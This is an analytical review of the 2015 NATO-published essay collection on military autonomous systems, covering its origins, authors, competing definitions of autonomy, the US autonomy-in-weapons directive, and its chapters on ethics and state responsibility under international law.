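# "Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers" (2015), edited by Andrew Williams and Paul Scharre

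## Who produced the book, who wrote it and who has used it

*Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers* (2015) is a collection of essays on military machines and software that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. These include aircraft that take off and land by themselves, programs that sift intelligence, and weapons that select their own targets. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities from Norfolk, Virginia, published the book as a free download. The editors were Andrew Williams, an analyst at the command's headquarters, and Paul Scharre, a former US Department of Defense official. Nineteen authors wrote the 13 chapters.

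The chapters fall into four parts. Scharre and Williams open with the basic concepts. Part two covers ethics, law and policy, part three operational risk, and part four the design and testing of autonomous systems. Readers who know the subject from the argument over "killer robots" may be surprised that ethics and international law take up only about sixty of the roughly 320 pages of main text. Part four alone, which includes chapters on sensors, interface design and simulation, takes up about ninety. In an afterword, Major-General Husniaux of the Belgian Air Force, then NATO's chief scientist, sets out topics for further research.

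The book is the second volume in the series "Innovation in Capability Development". General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the French officer who headed the command, started the series as a forum for new ideas. Williams was also lead editor of the first volume, on how to assess military operations. The command's name is on the title page, but a notice at the front states that all opinions are the contributors' alone and may differ from those of NATO or the contributors' employers.

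Paloméros describes the volume as peer-reviewed, and the editors thank external reviewers for scrutinising the drafts but do not explain how the review worked. They thank eleven people by name without distinguishing the reviewers from members of the research project behind the book, so a reader cannot tell who checked which chapter.

The front matter gives no date of publication. October 2015 is the most likely month, but the evidence is slight. The University of Amsterdam keeps a copy of chapter 7, Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), in a file with "October 2015" in its name. Two earlier dates are consistent with this. Scharre's footnotes cite web pages he visited on 23 March 2015, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof posted a draft of chapter 5, *The Varied Law of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), in February 2015, when the book was still marked as forthcoming.

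### From research project to book

The book grew out of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a US-led programme in which nations and organisations jointly study military capabilities. The programme's 2013–14 round brought together 19 nations, NATO and the European Union, figures that Paloméros repeats in the foreword. The project on autonomous systems was smaller. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) lists seven contributing nations: Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union were observers, although the Dutch did a substantial share of the work.

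Allied Command Transformation led the project, which consisted of five studies. It ran the studies of definitions and of military operations, and shared the study of human factors and ethics with the United States. Switzerland led the legal study, and the Czech Republic led the technology study. The full findings went into a volume of proceedings, which readers could request from the programme's secretariat. The public mostly saw the short policy guidance that Lieutenant Colonel Artur Kuptel and Williams issued on 29 October 2014 on behalf of the contributing nations and organisations.

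The guidance is about thirty pages long and addresses senior people in defence ministries, industry and universities. It covers air, land and sea, leaves out space and cyber operations, and concentrates on issues that need attention within five years. Its recommendations deal with definitions, military operations, law, ethics, human factors and public awareness. One is that states should consider building auditing and data retention into their systems to help show that they comply with international law. Kuptel and Williams also found too little evidence for the common sales claim that autonomy generally saves money, and asked that each system be judged on its lifetime costs.

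The guidance works well enough for busy officials, but it is hard to check because Kuptel and Williams left out all source citations for clarity and referred readers to the proceedings. It also presents the views of the group as a whole, so readers cannot tell which experts disagreed or about what. In the book, each author signs a chapter and supplies references. On attacks that endanger civilians, for example, the guidance contains a general statement that states must take feasible precautions, whereas Roorda goes through NATO's targeting procedure phase by phase and ties each duty to an article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions or to a passage of NATO doctrine.

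The authors do not always agree, and Scharre tells readers in the first chapter to expect competing views. One dispute is over the term "autonomous system", which the book uses in its title. Kuptel and Williams had written that people should ideally stop using the term, but conceded that it was too common to abandon. Roorda proposes dropping "autonomous" as a label for systems and weapons altogether, while Scharre uses it freely.

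The people involved also changed. Williams and Roorda had taken part in the project, but Paloméros mentions several new authors. Three contributors work for Canada's defence research agency, although Canada is not listed as a participant or an observer. Nobody from a Czech or Polish institution wrote a chapter, even though the Czech Republic had led the technology study. Husniaux's paragraphs on countering autonomous systems and on command and control repeat some of the guidance almost word for word.

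### The editors and the authors

Williams trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in public policy and worked for the British defence ministry's science laboratory before he joined NATO. As the project's lead analyst, he is the main link between the 2014 guidance and the book. Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then spent five years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the November 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive sets guidelines to reduce the risk that such a weapon fails and attacks an unintended target. By 2015 Scharre had moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

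Kuptel and Williams regarded the United States as the leading country for published policy of this kind. Scharre, one of the book's two editors, had therefore helped to write the most important government document on the book's subject. That gives his chapter authority on how officials think about these weapons, but he was hardly a disinterested judge of whether their approach was sound.

| Part | Chapter | Author | Profession in 2015 |
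|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1. Opportunity and challenge | Paul Scharre | Think-tank fellow, former defence official |
| 1 | 2. Defining autonomy | Andrew Williams | NATO operational analyst |
| 2 | 3. Ethical development | Chris Mayer | US Army officer, philosopher at West Point |
| 2 | 4. Legal implications of use | Roberta Arnold | Swiss military magistrate |
| 2 | 5. The varied law of autonomous weapons | Rebecca Crootof | Lawyer, doctoral student at Yale |
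| 2 | 6. Civilian driverless vehicles | James Anderson, John Matsumura | Lawyer and engineer at the RAND Corporation |
| 3 | 7. NATO's targeting process | Mark Roorda | Dutch marine, doctoral student in law |
| 3 | 8. Choosing the level of autonomy | Erik Theunissen, Brandon Suarez | Defence academy professor; engineer at a drone maker |
| 3 | 9. Auditable policies | Tom Keeley | President of a technology company |
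| 4 | 10. Human interaction design | Pertti Saariluoma | Cognitive scientist |
| 4 | 11. Passive optical sensors | Christoph Sulzbachner, Christian Zinner, Thomas Kadiofsky | Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology |
| 4 | 12. Crewed and uncrewed aircraft in teams | Benoit Arbour, Matthew MacLeod, Sean Bourdon | Canadian defence scientists |
| 4 | 13. Agent-based simulation | Andreas Tolk | Computer scientist at a private company |

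Eight of the nineteen authors worked for NATO, a defence ministry, a military academy or the armed forces, and three more worked for private companies. Their experience gives the book its practical detail. Roorda, for example, had taken part in targeting in Afghanistan as a forward air controller, the person who directs aircraft onto targets from the ground, and can describe how a commander reaches a decision. But the group is narrow. None of the authors worked for a campaign group, a humanitarian organisation or a UN body, and all of them came from NATO countries or the partner states Austria, Finland and Switzerland. Readers mostly encounter the views of critics of autonomous weapons through authors who are answering them.

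Commercial interest is a smaller problem. Keeley writes about how to audit a machine's decisions. He invented KEEL Technology, which is trademarked, and describes his recent work as finding techniques that let devices exercise judgement. His argument may be good, but this is the chapter where it would help most to know who the reviewers were. Suarez worked for General Atomics, which makes the Predator B drone, and Tolk, who argues for much wider use of simulation in testing, was chief scientist of a company called SimIS.

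### The debate the book entered

Scholars had been arguing about autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, but Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, trace the livelier international debate to two documents from 2012. These were Scharre's directive and *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released that November. Schmitt (2013) recounts the release in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an early reply to the report. Campaigners wanted states to ban the weapons before anyone fielded them. Roorda sums up their worries as whether a machine can make the judgements that the law of armed conflict demands, whether it is wrong to let a machine decide about the use of force at all, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

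Diplomats took up the subject quickly. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, describes how the idea of a ban went from a proposal in an NGO report to the topic of a meeting of more than eighty states. They met in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The British think tank Chatham House and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already held expert meetings that February and March. States met again in April 2015 and April 2016, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). That report dates the first meeting to April 2014, while Kuptel and Williams date it to May.

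The book was published in October 2015, between the second and third of these sessions. Scharre spoke at the second, on 13 April 2015, and in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) he divides autonomy into the same three dimensions as in the book's first chapter.

The ban campaign asked whether states should have autonomous weapons, while the NATO-led project assumed that coalitions needed guidance on developing, using and defending against autonomous systems. Kuptel and Williams called for open public debate and credited Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, with helping to bring about the 2014 meeting. But in the same document they complained about the term "killer robots" and advised policymakers not to let negative media coverage deter them.

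### Reviews, citations and readers

Brigadier General Henrik Sommer, the Danish officer whose division produced the series, reports in the preface that readers had downloaded the first volume almost 4,000 times, that several NATO and national courses required it, and that it had influenced US doctrine. He expected this second volume to do as well. It is hard to establish whether it did, because reviews of the whole volume, if there are any, are difficult to find, and similar figures for its downloads or its use in teaching do not seem to be public.

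Interest in single chapters is better documented. The research archive SSRN counts 852 downloads and more than 4,500 abstract views for Crootof's chapter. Those are respectable numbers for a legal essay, but they are weak evidence of interest in the book. Crootof put the chapter online months before the book was published, and SSRN readers had no need to open the NATO volume. Crootof's much longer law review article on killer robots, published the same year, may well have drawn readers to the chapter. Roorda's chapter can also be read without opening the book, since the University of Amsterdam offers it as a separate file.

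Within NATO, the 2014 guidance may have been more widely read than the book. Haider and Catarrasi (2016) discussed the legal and ethical side of automation in NATO forces, a large part of the book's subject, in their introduction to *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, a study for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research body in Germany. They cited the guidance but did not mention the book, though one introduction cannot show what other NATO staff were reading. They also observed that NATO doctrine did not deal with the legal and ethical problems autonomous weapons might raise, and that NATO still had no official definition of such a weapon, a year after Williams had devoted a long chapter to defining autonomy. Allied Command Transformation was by then working on a concept for countering unmanned autonomous systems, a subject on which the book has no chapter.

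## How the book defines autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. Scharre notes in the opening chapter that "autonomous robot" may suggest a Roomba vacuum cleaner to one person and the Terminator to another. His simplest definition of autonomy is the ability of a machine, whether hardware or software, to perform a task without human input. This is broad enough to include anti-lock brakes and thermostats, so Scharre compares machines along three dimensions, which he thinks people confuse because they use the same word for all of them.

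### Scharre's three dimensions

The book's three dimensions of autonomy are the command relationship between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the task the machine performs. In the command relationship, a machine may work for a while and then wait for a person (in the loop), work on its own under a supervisor who can step in (on the loop), or work with nobody able to intervene (out of the loop). Sophistication ranges from simple mechanical responses, such as a tripwire's, through rule-based programs to machines that learn behaviour nobody could have predicted from their code.

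Scharre's best example compares a mine with a toaster. He classes both as "out of the loop" because nobody supervises them once they are set. They are also equally sophisticated, since both work by a simple mechanical switch. They differ only in their task, which is killing people for the mine and browning bread for the toaster. Asking only how autonomous each device is would therefore not distinguish them. The example is not perfect, since the owner of a toaster can usually stop it early. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is more sophisticated than an old mechanical one, but it has the same task and command relationship.

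Scharre therefore argues that asking when machines will reach "full autonomy" is meaningless. An autonomous car drives itself, but a person still picks the destination, so the car is autonomous for some functions and not for others. A more intelligent machine also doesn't necessarily take over more tasks.

Scharre calls the three dimensions independent. Logically they are, but in practice one can constrain another. For example, at least 30 countries had, or were developing, human-supervised defences that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Those attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, so the task largely determines the command relationship. Sophistication is the vaguest dimension, and Scharre admits that there are no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" machines. Williams tries to draw such a boundary in the next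 chapter.

### Systems, platforms and crews

Williams reviews the terms in common use, taking most definitions from public documents. He tried out his findings on experts at workshops during the 2013–14 project.

Williams argues that a system in defence is the whole capability, including the crew, the communications links and the vehicle, while the platform is the part that carries out the operation. A Predator drone has nobody aboard, so the platform is unmanned, but an extensive ground crew operates and supports it, so the system is manned. The boundary of a system is a matter of choice, because a flight-control computer is part of an aircraft, which may be part of an air defence network, which is part of a national defence system. People are in command at some level, so Williams concludes that a completely autonomous defence system is impossible. A higher "level of autonomy" means control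 has moved from one part of the system to another, for example from the ground station to the aircraft.

Yet one of his examples is a tiny target-finding drone that he calls "completely autonomous" once it has its initial instructions. He can call it that because he draws the boundary around the drone and leaves out the people who launch it. This follows his rule that writers must state their boundary, but it also shows how easily a writer can change whether a system counts as autonomous by moving the boundary.

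Williams thinks it is misleading to focus on whether a platform is unmanned. A crew may control every movement of an unmanned aircraft from the ground, while controllers on Earth may handle some functions of a spacecraft with people aboard. NATO's glossary once defined a drone as an unmanned vehicle that carries out its mission without outside guidance, which would have excluded a remotely piloted Predator. NATO had deleted the entry by 2014. Williams is less careful with "robot", which he treats as interchangeable with "autonomous system". He finds the definitions of the two terms indistinguishable, although one of the four definitions of "robot" he quotes covers machines under remote control.

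Williams's own definition depends most on the distinction between automatic and autonomous functions. An automatic function applies fixed rules to a restricted set of inputs and produces a limited range of outputs. An autonomous function makes choices within limits set by its designers, and the same inputs do not always produce the same output. Williams takes from British doctrine the idea that people can predict an autonomous aircraft's overall behaviour, but perhaps not each action.

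### Levels of autonomy

Defence officials wanted levels of autonomy partly to check whether a programme was making progress. Williams sorts the many scales for measuring these levels into three kinds.

The simplest definitions are scales, such as the ten-level one by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it presents options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5, which corresponds to a human in the loop, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, which corresponds to a human on the loop, it gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and keeps the person less and less informed, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

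Scales that rank autonomy by level are easy to understand and to write into a policy. But the steps between levels have no fixed size, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. Williams also objects that such scales do not refer to specific functions. A landmine would presumably score 10 on Sheridan's scale, the same as a machine that could plan and fight a campaign.

Multidimensional scales score each function separately. Proud and two colleagues, working for NASA's Johnson Space Center, based one on the four stages of decision-making described by the American strategist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. Each stage has eight levels. At level 1 of "act", only a person can carry out the decision. At level 3 the computer needs a person's approval to carry it out, and at level 8 it proceeds without allowing any human interaction. A spacecraft could therefore gather data at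 level 8 but fire its engines at level 3.

Williams complains that it is unclear what to do when a system's levels differ between dimensions, and he gives a formula for the number of possible combinations. For l levels and d dimensions, he counts the ways to choose d items from l × d. Proud's scale has eight levels and four dimensions, so the formula gives 35,960 ways to choose 4 items from 32. This is too high because it includes selections with two levels for "observe" and none for "act". A system has exactly one level on each dimension, so the correct number is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096. That is still too many profiles to compare easily, but it is a serious problem only for someone who wants a single overall score. Proud and colleagues wanted to help designers choose a suitable level for each function, and different levels are an advantage for that purpose.

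The third kind of scale includes conditions outside the machine. Williams's example is the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, produced by a group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors break a mission into sub-tasks and score each one for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human interface (how much the machine relies on its operator). They then weight and average the scores and combine them with those of the next level up. A vehicle that can cross rubble unaided can therefore rank above one that can only cross an empty car park.

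However, an average can hide the score for the function people care about most. Suppose a mission has three equally weighted sub-tasks, and a machine scores 9, 9 and 0 for independence from its operator, with the 0 for the decision to fire. Its average is 6. A machine that scores 6 on all three has the same average, but its operator has much less control over the weapon.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of these studies and found them unhelpful for design because they concentrated on the computer and neglected how it would work with its operators. It also concluded that a system could be at several levels at once during a mission. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks fall to the person and which to the computer, let that division vary by mission phase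 and rank in the chain of command, and make the trade-offs visible. Scharre cites this advice in support of his own three dimensions. The board's objection is stronger against Sheridan's ladder than against Proud's scale, which already separates the functions.

### Williams's definition

Williams defines "autonomous functioning in a system" rather than "autonomous system". The term means that a system, platform or piece of software carries out a task without human intervention. He lists all three to distinguish platforms from systems, and because autonomous functions often originate in software.

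The behaviour must result from computer programming interacting with the external environment. Computer scientists at the workshops suggested this requirement because most other definitions would fit an insect as well as a machine. The behaviours may include reasoning and problem solving, adaptation to unexpected situations, self-direction, and learning. Williams warns that a machine may appear to learn without learning as animals do.

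He adds that design trade-offs, the complexity of the mission, the environment, and legal or policy constraints determine which functions are autonomous and how far operators can direct or cancel them. An optional last part contrasts autonomous functions with automated ones, which also run without human intervention but have fixed inputs, rules and outputs and are largely predictable.

Williams had listed seven characteristics of an autonomous agent, from having goals and sensing the world to evaluating its actions and adapting. Experts at a workshop discussed the list at length but did not agree on what makes a system autonomous. Earlier drafts of the definition had required all the characteristics, and the participants preferred something more flexible. The book's definition is therefore a working compromise rather than an agreed technical standard.

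Williams prefers the term "system with autonomous functions" for several reasons. Calling a whole machine autonomous suggests human qualities, which leads some people to misuse the term and others to be needlessly cautious. It also doesn't specify which of the machine's many functions are autonomous. It treats autonomy as the machine's defining feature, though autonomy may one day be as ordinary as a radio. Above all, he thinks the label distracts people from how much control a human can and should have.

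These are good reasons, but the wording Williams recommends does not quite fit them. He criticises the phrase "system with autonomous capabilities" for implying that the system possesses autonomy, but two pages later he recommends "system with autonomous functions", which has the same implication.

### Mines, missiles and other hard cases

A definition of autonomy should classify familiar devices predictably. In her chapter on law, Crootof applies the project's definition and classes tripwire mines as automated, but sea mines that release a torpedo as autonomous. This seems sensible because the sea mine is clearly the more capable weapon, but it is harder to say which part of the definition separates the two.

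The sea mine has sensors and a program, and it attacks without human intervention, so it fits the opening of the definition. But if the program releases the torpedo whenever a signal matches a stored pattern, the mine is following fixed rules and belongs with the automated functions in the last part. The list of behaviours does not settle the matter, because in the definition autonomous behaviour "may include" reasoning, adaptation and so on. In the table that explains the definition, Williams writes that the behaviour must include at least one of them. Far more machines therefore qualify as autonomous under the definition alone than under the definition read with the table.

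The Harpy, an Israeli munition, raises the same difficulty. It searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its target parameters. Scharre cites it as one of the few existing weapons that select and engage specific targets on their own. If those parameters are fixed, the Harpy is automated under Williams's definition. Williams might accept this, because he suggests that most defence systems now labelled autonomous would be better described as automatic. But his definition of autonomy would then exclude weapons at the centre of the policy debate.

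The test of determinism has another problem. Williams argues that an autonomous machine's outputs are probabilistic because they depend on random changes in the environment, but a thermostat's outputs also depend on random changes in the weather. In a footnote, he anticipates a related objection that if designers know the probabilities of the different outputs, the machine may just be a very complicated automatic one. He replies that designers could probably not build useful systems that way, and that truly self-governing machines must learn and adapt.

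Image-recognition software makes that reply look weak. Engineers can train a program to recognise vehicles and then freeze it, so that it no longer adapts and always gives the same answer for the same picture. The program is then deterministic, yet people may find it very hard to predict how it will classify a picture it has not met before. Williams treats fixed rules and predictable behaviour as if they went together, but in this case they do not. Such software is no longer unusual. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine.

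Williams himself writes that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to how much human control is appropriate. He is right that a simple machine, such as a mine, can be as hard to call back as a sophisticated one. But he goes too far, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has less control over it. Even with a working stop button, the commander may not know when to press it. The definition should have treated predictability as a separate question instead of using it to decide whether a function counts as autonomous.

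### The US directive

The US definition avoids most of these difficulties because it does not mention learning or adaptation. In the directive's 2012 wording, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In Scharre's terms, this specifies the task and the command relationship but ignores the system's sophistication. The match is not surprising, since Scharre led the group that drafted the directive. A missile defence system that a crew can switch off still counts as autonomous, because it can fire without a further decision from them.

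A tripwire mine might count too, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempts mines from its policy. The table compares how the three definitions treat the devices discussed so far.

| Device | Scharre's simplest definition | Williams's definition | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat | Autonomous | Automated | Not a weapon |
| Tripwire mine | Autonomous | Automated | Exempt |
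| Sea mine that releases a torpedo | Autonomous | Autonomous for Crootof; automated if its rules are fixed | Exempt as a mine |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated if its target parameters are fixed | Autonomous weapon |
| Supervised missile defence | Autonomous | Automated if its rules are fixed | Autonomous weapon |

American officials were already writing about autonomous functions, as Williams proposes, before the book came out. The directive's opening lines set policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", although its definition applies the word "autonomous" to the whole weapon.

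The Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this the first major update. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, but a Pentagon official told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch (2023) found the new policy inadequate but agreed that it did not radically change the old one. The new text kept the phrase about functions. Its definition changed "a human operator" to "an operator", which matters little as long as operators are people.

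The definition's practical effect is hard to judge. Certain autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use, but in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived the review, which the policy allows for urgent military need.

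A larger revision may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (DefenseScoop, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hurried update could weaken testing and human judgement over the use of force.

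Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons. They argue that officials still picture a drone or a munition when they read the definition, even though a program may soon combine sensor data, choose targets and assign them to hundreds of drones. Williams's problem of where a system ends now has practical consequences. He included software in his definition, so the 2015 text is already broader on this point than officials' reading of the directive. The change could also make the category very wide, because Bondar and Mande would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, possibly including programs that only recommend targets, unless the definition still required the agent to act without an operator.

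### What later writers kept

Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) drew directly on both chapters in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). They adopted Scharre's three dimensions and based their definition of autonomy on Williams's, keeping the idea that a machine performs a task without human input through the interaction of its programming with the environment. They left out the list of behaviours and the contrast with automated functions. The shorter definition clearly covers the torpedo-releasing mine and the Harpy, but it also covers a programmable thermostat.

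Taddeo and Blanchard quote NATO's 2020 glossary, which defines an autonomous system as one that relies on acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation, and that may act unpredictably. This is close to the part of Williams's definition that SIPRI dropped.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same disagreement in the American debate. One official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop". In the book's terms this is wrong, because the directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets without waiting for an operator.

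Disagreements over these terms now also affect contracts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in "fully autonomous" weapons. Scharre had warned that "fully autonomous" means little unless the speaker specifies which task is autonomous.

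Williams advises keeping "unmanned" and "autonomous" apart, but the Pentagon still blurs them. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission, which is to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building "unmanned capabilities" quickly and cheaply. An unmanned system can be far from autonomous. In the war in Ukraine, CSIS reports, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with a single first-person-view drone.

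## What the book says about ethics and international law

In chapter 3, Mayer argues that a state may sometimes be obliged, not just permitted, to use autonomous systems. He starts from the state's obligation to protect its citizens. Soldiers accept danger but keep their human rights, and Mayer follows the philosopher Brian Orend in holding that the state owes them proper training and working equipment. Enemy civilians must also be protected. Soldiers may never aim at them, and the military value of a target must outweigh any civilian harm the attackers foresee.

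### A duty to use autonomous systems

Mayer argues that a state has a duty to develop and use an autonomous system if it can do a job with much less risk to soldiers, no more risk to civilians and no prohibitive cost. His example is a base in a combat zone where soldiers who patrol the perimeter routinely face attack. If an affordable machine could patrol as well as they do and use lethal force against intruders, the state would arguably owe it to the soldiers to send the machine instead. Mayer makes similar arguments for systems that reduce harm to civilians and for systems that do the same work for less money.

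He expects such benefits because machines do not tire, fear for their lives or take revenge for dead comrades. But he assumes that the technology will work as well as its supporters expect. This is a fair way to isolate the ethical questions, though a defence ministry cannot learn from the chapter whether it has the duty now.

The patrol example is also less persuasive than it looks, because a gun that a soldier fires by remote control from inside the base would keep the patrol just as safe. The duty to protect soldiers is a reason to take people off the perimeter, but it is a reason to take them out of the decision to fire only if the remote link is unreliable or the base has too few operators. Mayer lists coping with these two problems among the advantages of autonomy, but his example involves neither.

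Mayer reports the objections to autonomous weapons at length. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that no machine can tell fighters from bystanders, and that nobody has a way to measure disproportionate suffering. Mayer himself would require, at a minimum, that an autonomous weapon pose no more risk to civilians than human soldiers do. Hackers might also seize a weapon, or drive an unarmed supply truck into a crowd. A supervisor who can shut the machine down would help, but the connection may give hackers another way in, and supervision takes up some of the staff time that autonomy saves. To show how much harm a loss of control can do, Mayer cites a South African army gun that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

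Some objections would remain even if the machines worked perfectly. People who fight from a distance may stop thinking about those they kill, and leaders may go to war more readily. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that armed robots could displace the ideal of selfless service and the military virtues that go with it. Enemies who can no longer reach soldiers may attack civilians instead.

The risk of attacks on civilians is a bigger problem for Mayer than he acknowledges, because the duty he describes applies only if civilians face no added risk. To show that there is no added risk, a state would have to predict how the enemy would respond as well as test how accurately the machine shoots.

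For Mayer, the most significant question is whether a machine may take a human life at all. Many people think that intentional killing is permissible only in self-defence, and a machine has no right to defend itself. Critics add that a machine cannot act for the state as a soldier does. Supporters reply that the weapon does not decide anything, and that people are responsible for what it does because they choose where to send it and what it may attack. Mayer does not pick a side, and recommends that policymakers explain whether such systems actually "decide" to attack.

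The supporters' reply works for a weapon that operates briefly in a small, empty area, but it becomes weaker as the area and the time grow. A guided missile has no right of self-defence either, and few people think this makes it wrong to fire one. But Mayer distinguishes several decisions, including choosing a target and judging whether nearby civilians rule out an attack. People can set the criteria for a target in advance, but not weigh the danger to a family that happens to walk past six hours later.

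### When a state is responsible

In chapter 4, Arnold concludes that the law of state responsibility can deal with harm from autonomous systems. She writes that a human is always somewhere "in the loop", but she uses the phrase more loosely than Scharre does, to include people who program the target parameters beforehand.

Most of the rules she relies on are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a codification by a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A claimant does not have to prove that a particular person is guilty, as a criminal prosecutor does.

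The acts of armed forces are straightforward to attribute to a state. Soldiers and defence officials are organs of the state, so their decisions to program and launch a weapon count as the state's own. Under two treaties on the law of armed conflict, a state is also responsible for all acts by members of its forces, which Arnold takes to include acts outside their official duties.

A state might plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. Arnold notes that a state cannot use this defence if its own negligence or recklessness caused the harm. She could have gone further, because Article 23 of the Commission's text also excludes a state that "has assumed the risk". A government that fields a weapon knowing that nobody can fully predict its behaviour has arguably done so. Under Article 27, a state may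 still owe compensation even if the defence succeeds, and Arnold suggests that states agree on the amount when they cannot locate the fault.

Some of her citations are wrong. She cites Article 5 for the general rule that a wrongful act makes a state responsible, but that rule is in Article 1, and Article 5 concerns bodies that exercise governmental authority. This error is harmless because her wording closely follows the commentary on Article 1 in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*. It is more misleading that she lists "compliance with peremptory norms" among the defences. Under Article 26, none of the defences can excuse breaking a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide.

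Arnold also goes too far when she writes that harm from autonomous weapons in the hands of non-state groups "cannot be attributed to any state". Article 8 attributes a group's conduct to a state if the group acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. Her statement is correct for a criminal gang acting on its own, but not for a militia that launches drones on a government's orders. Her conclusion allows for "de facto" state agents, so she probably did not mean the statement to be absolute.

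Arnold's main conclusion is that states do not need a special treaty to settle who is responsible when an autonomous system malfunctions or misbehaves. She does not rule out a treaty on autonomous weapons for other purposes. She is right about attribution. But she also writes that existing principles adequately regulate the consequences of harmful acts, which is harder to defend because, under the second half of Article 2, a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation.

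The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Judges ask what a reasonable commander would have expected. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested weapon against vehicles on a road that civilians have left, and it mistakes a lone bus for a troop carrier. The attack may have been lawful given what the commander knew. If so, the state may owe the passengers' families nothing, even though nobody disputes whose weapon it was. The families would need a rule that makes states pay for some lawful harm, because a treaty on attribution would not help them.

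Arnold admits that finding an effective remedy is the main practical difficulty. Only states can bring claims under the law of state responsibility, so individual victims have to rely on human rights law, criminal law or civil suits. The Commission's Article 48 helps a little, since it lets other states demand reparation for victims when the obligation is owed to the whole international community, but those states must be willing to act. Crootof adds in the next chapter that courts usually give foreign states immunity from civil suits over human rights abuses committed abroad, which removes one of the alternatives. Arnold replies that none of this is specific to autonomous systems. That is true, but it doesn't help the victims, and it is a reason to reform the general law as well.

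### Other sources of law

Crootof thinks lawyers have concentrated too much on the law of armed conflict. When she wrote, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, and states had not used them consistently enough to create customary law (general practices that states accept as binding). Other rules therefore apply indirectly, depending on where and how a state uses the weapon.

Crootof's best evidence is the text of Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol. It requires a state that studies or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited by the Protocol "or by any other rule of international law" that binds the state. A reviewer must therefore check more than the law of armed conflict. Crootof counted 173 states as parties to the Protocol, and many lawyers thought that customary law required similar reviews from the rest.

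A weapon fails the review if it is indiscriminate by nature, as biological weapons are, or if it causes unnecessary suffering, as poisoned bullets do. Crootof sees no reason why autonomous weapons as a class should fail, though particular designs might, and she wants reviews at every stage of development. Arnold relies on the same reviews to deal with machines that become harder to predict. Neither explains how a reviewer should test a weapon whose behaviour depends on surroundings it has not yet encountered.

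Crootof also argues that states already use autonomous weapons lawfully, for instance in the Korean demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians. Her definition covers any weapon system with autonomous functions, including a patrol vehicle and a device that only jams signals. It is much broader than the US definition, so her claim is easier to support than it would be for weapons that choose whom to kill.

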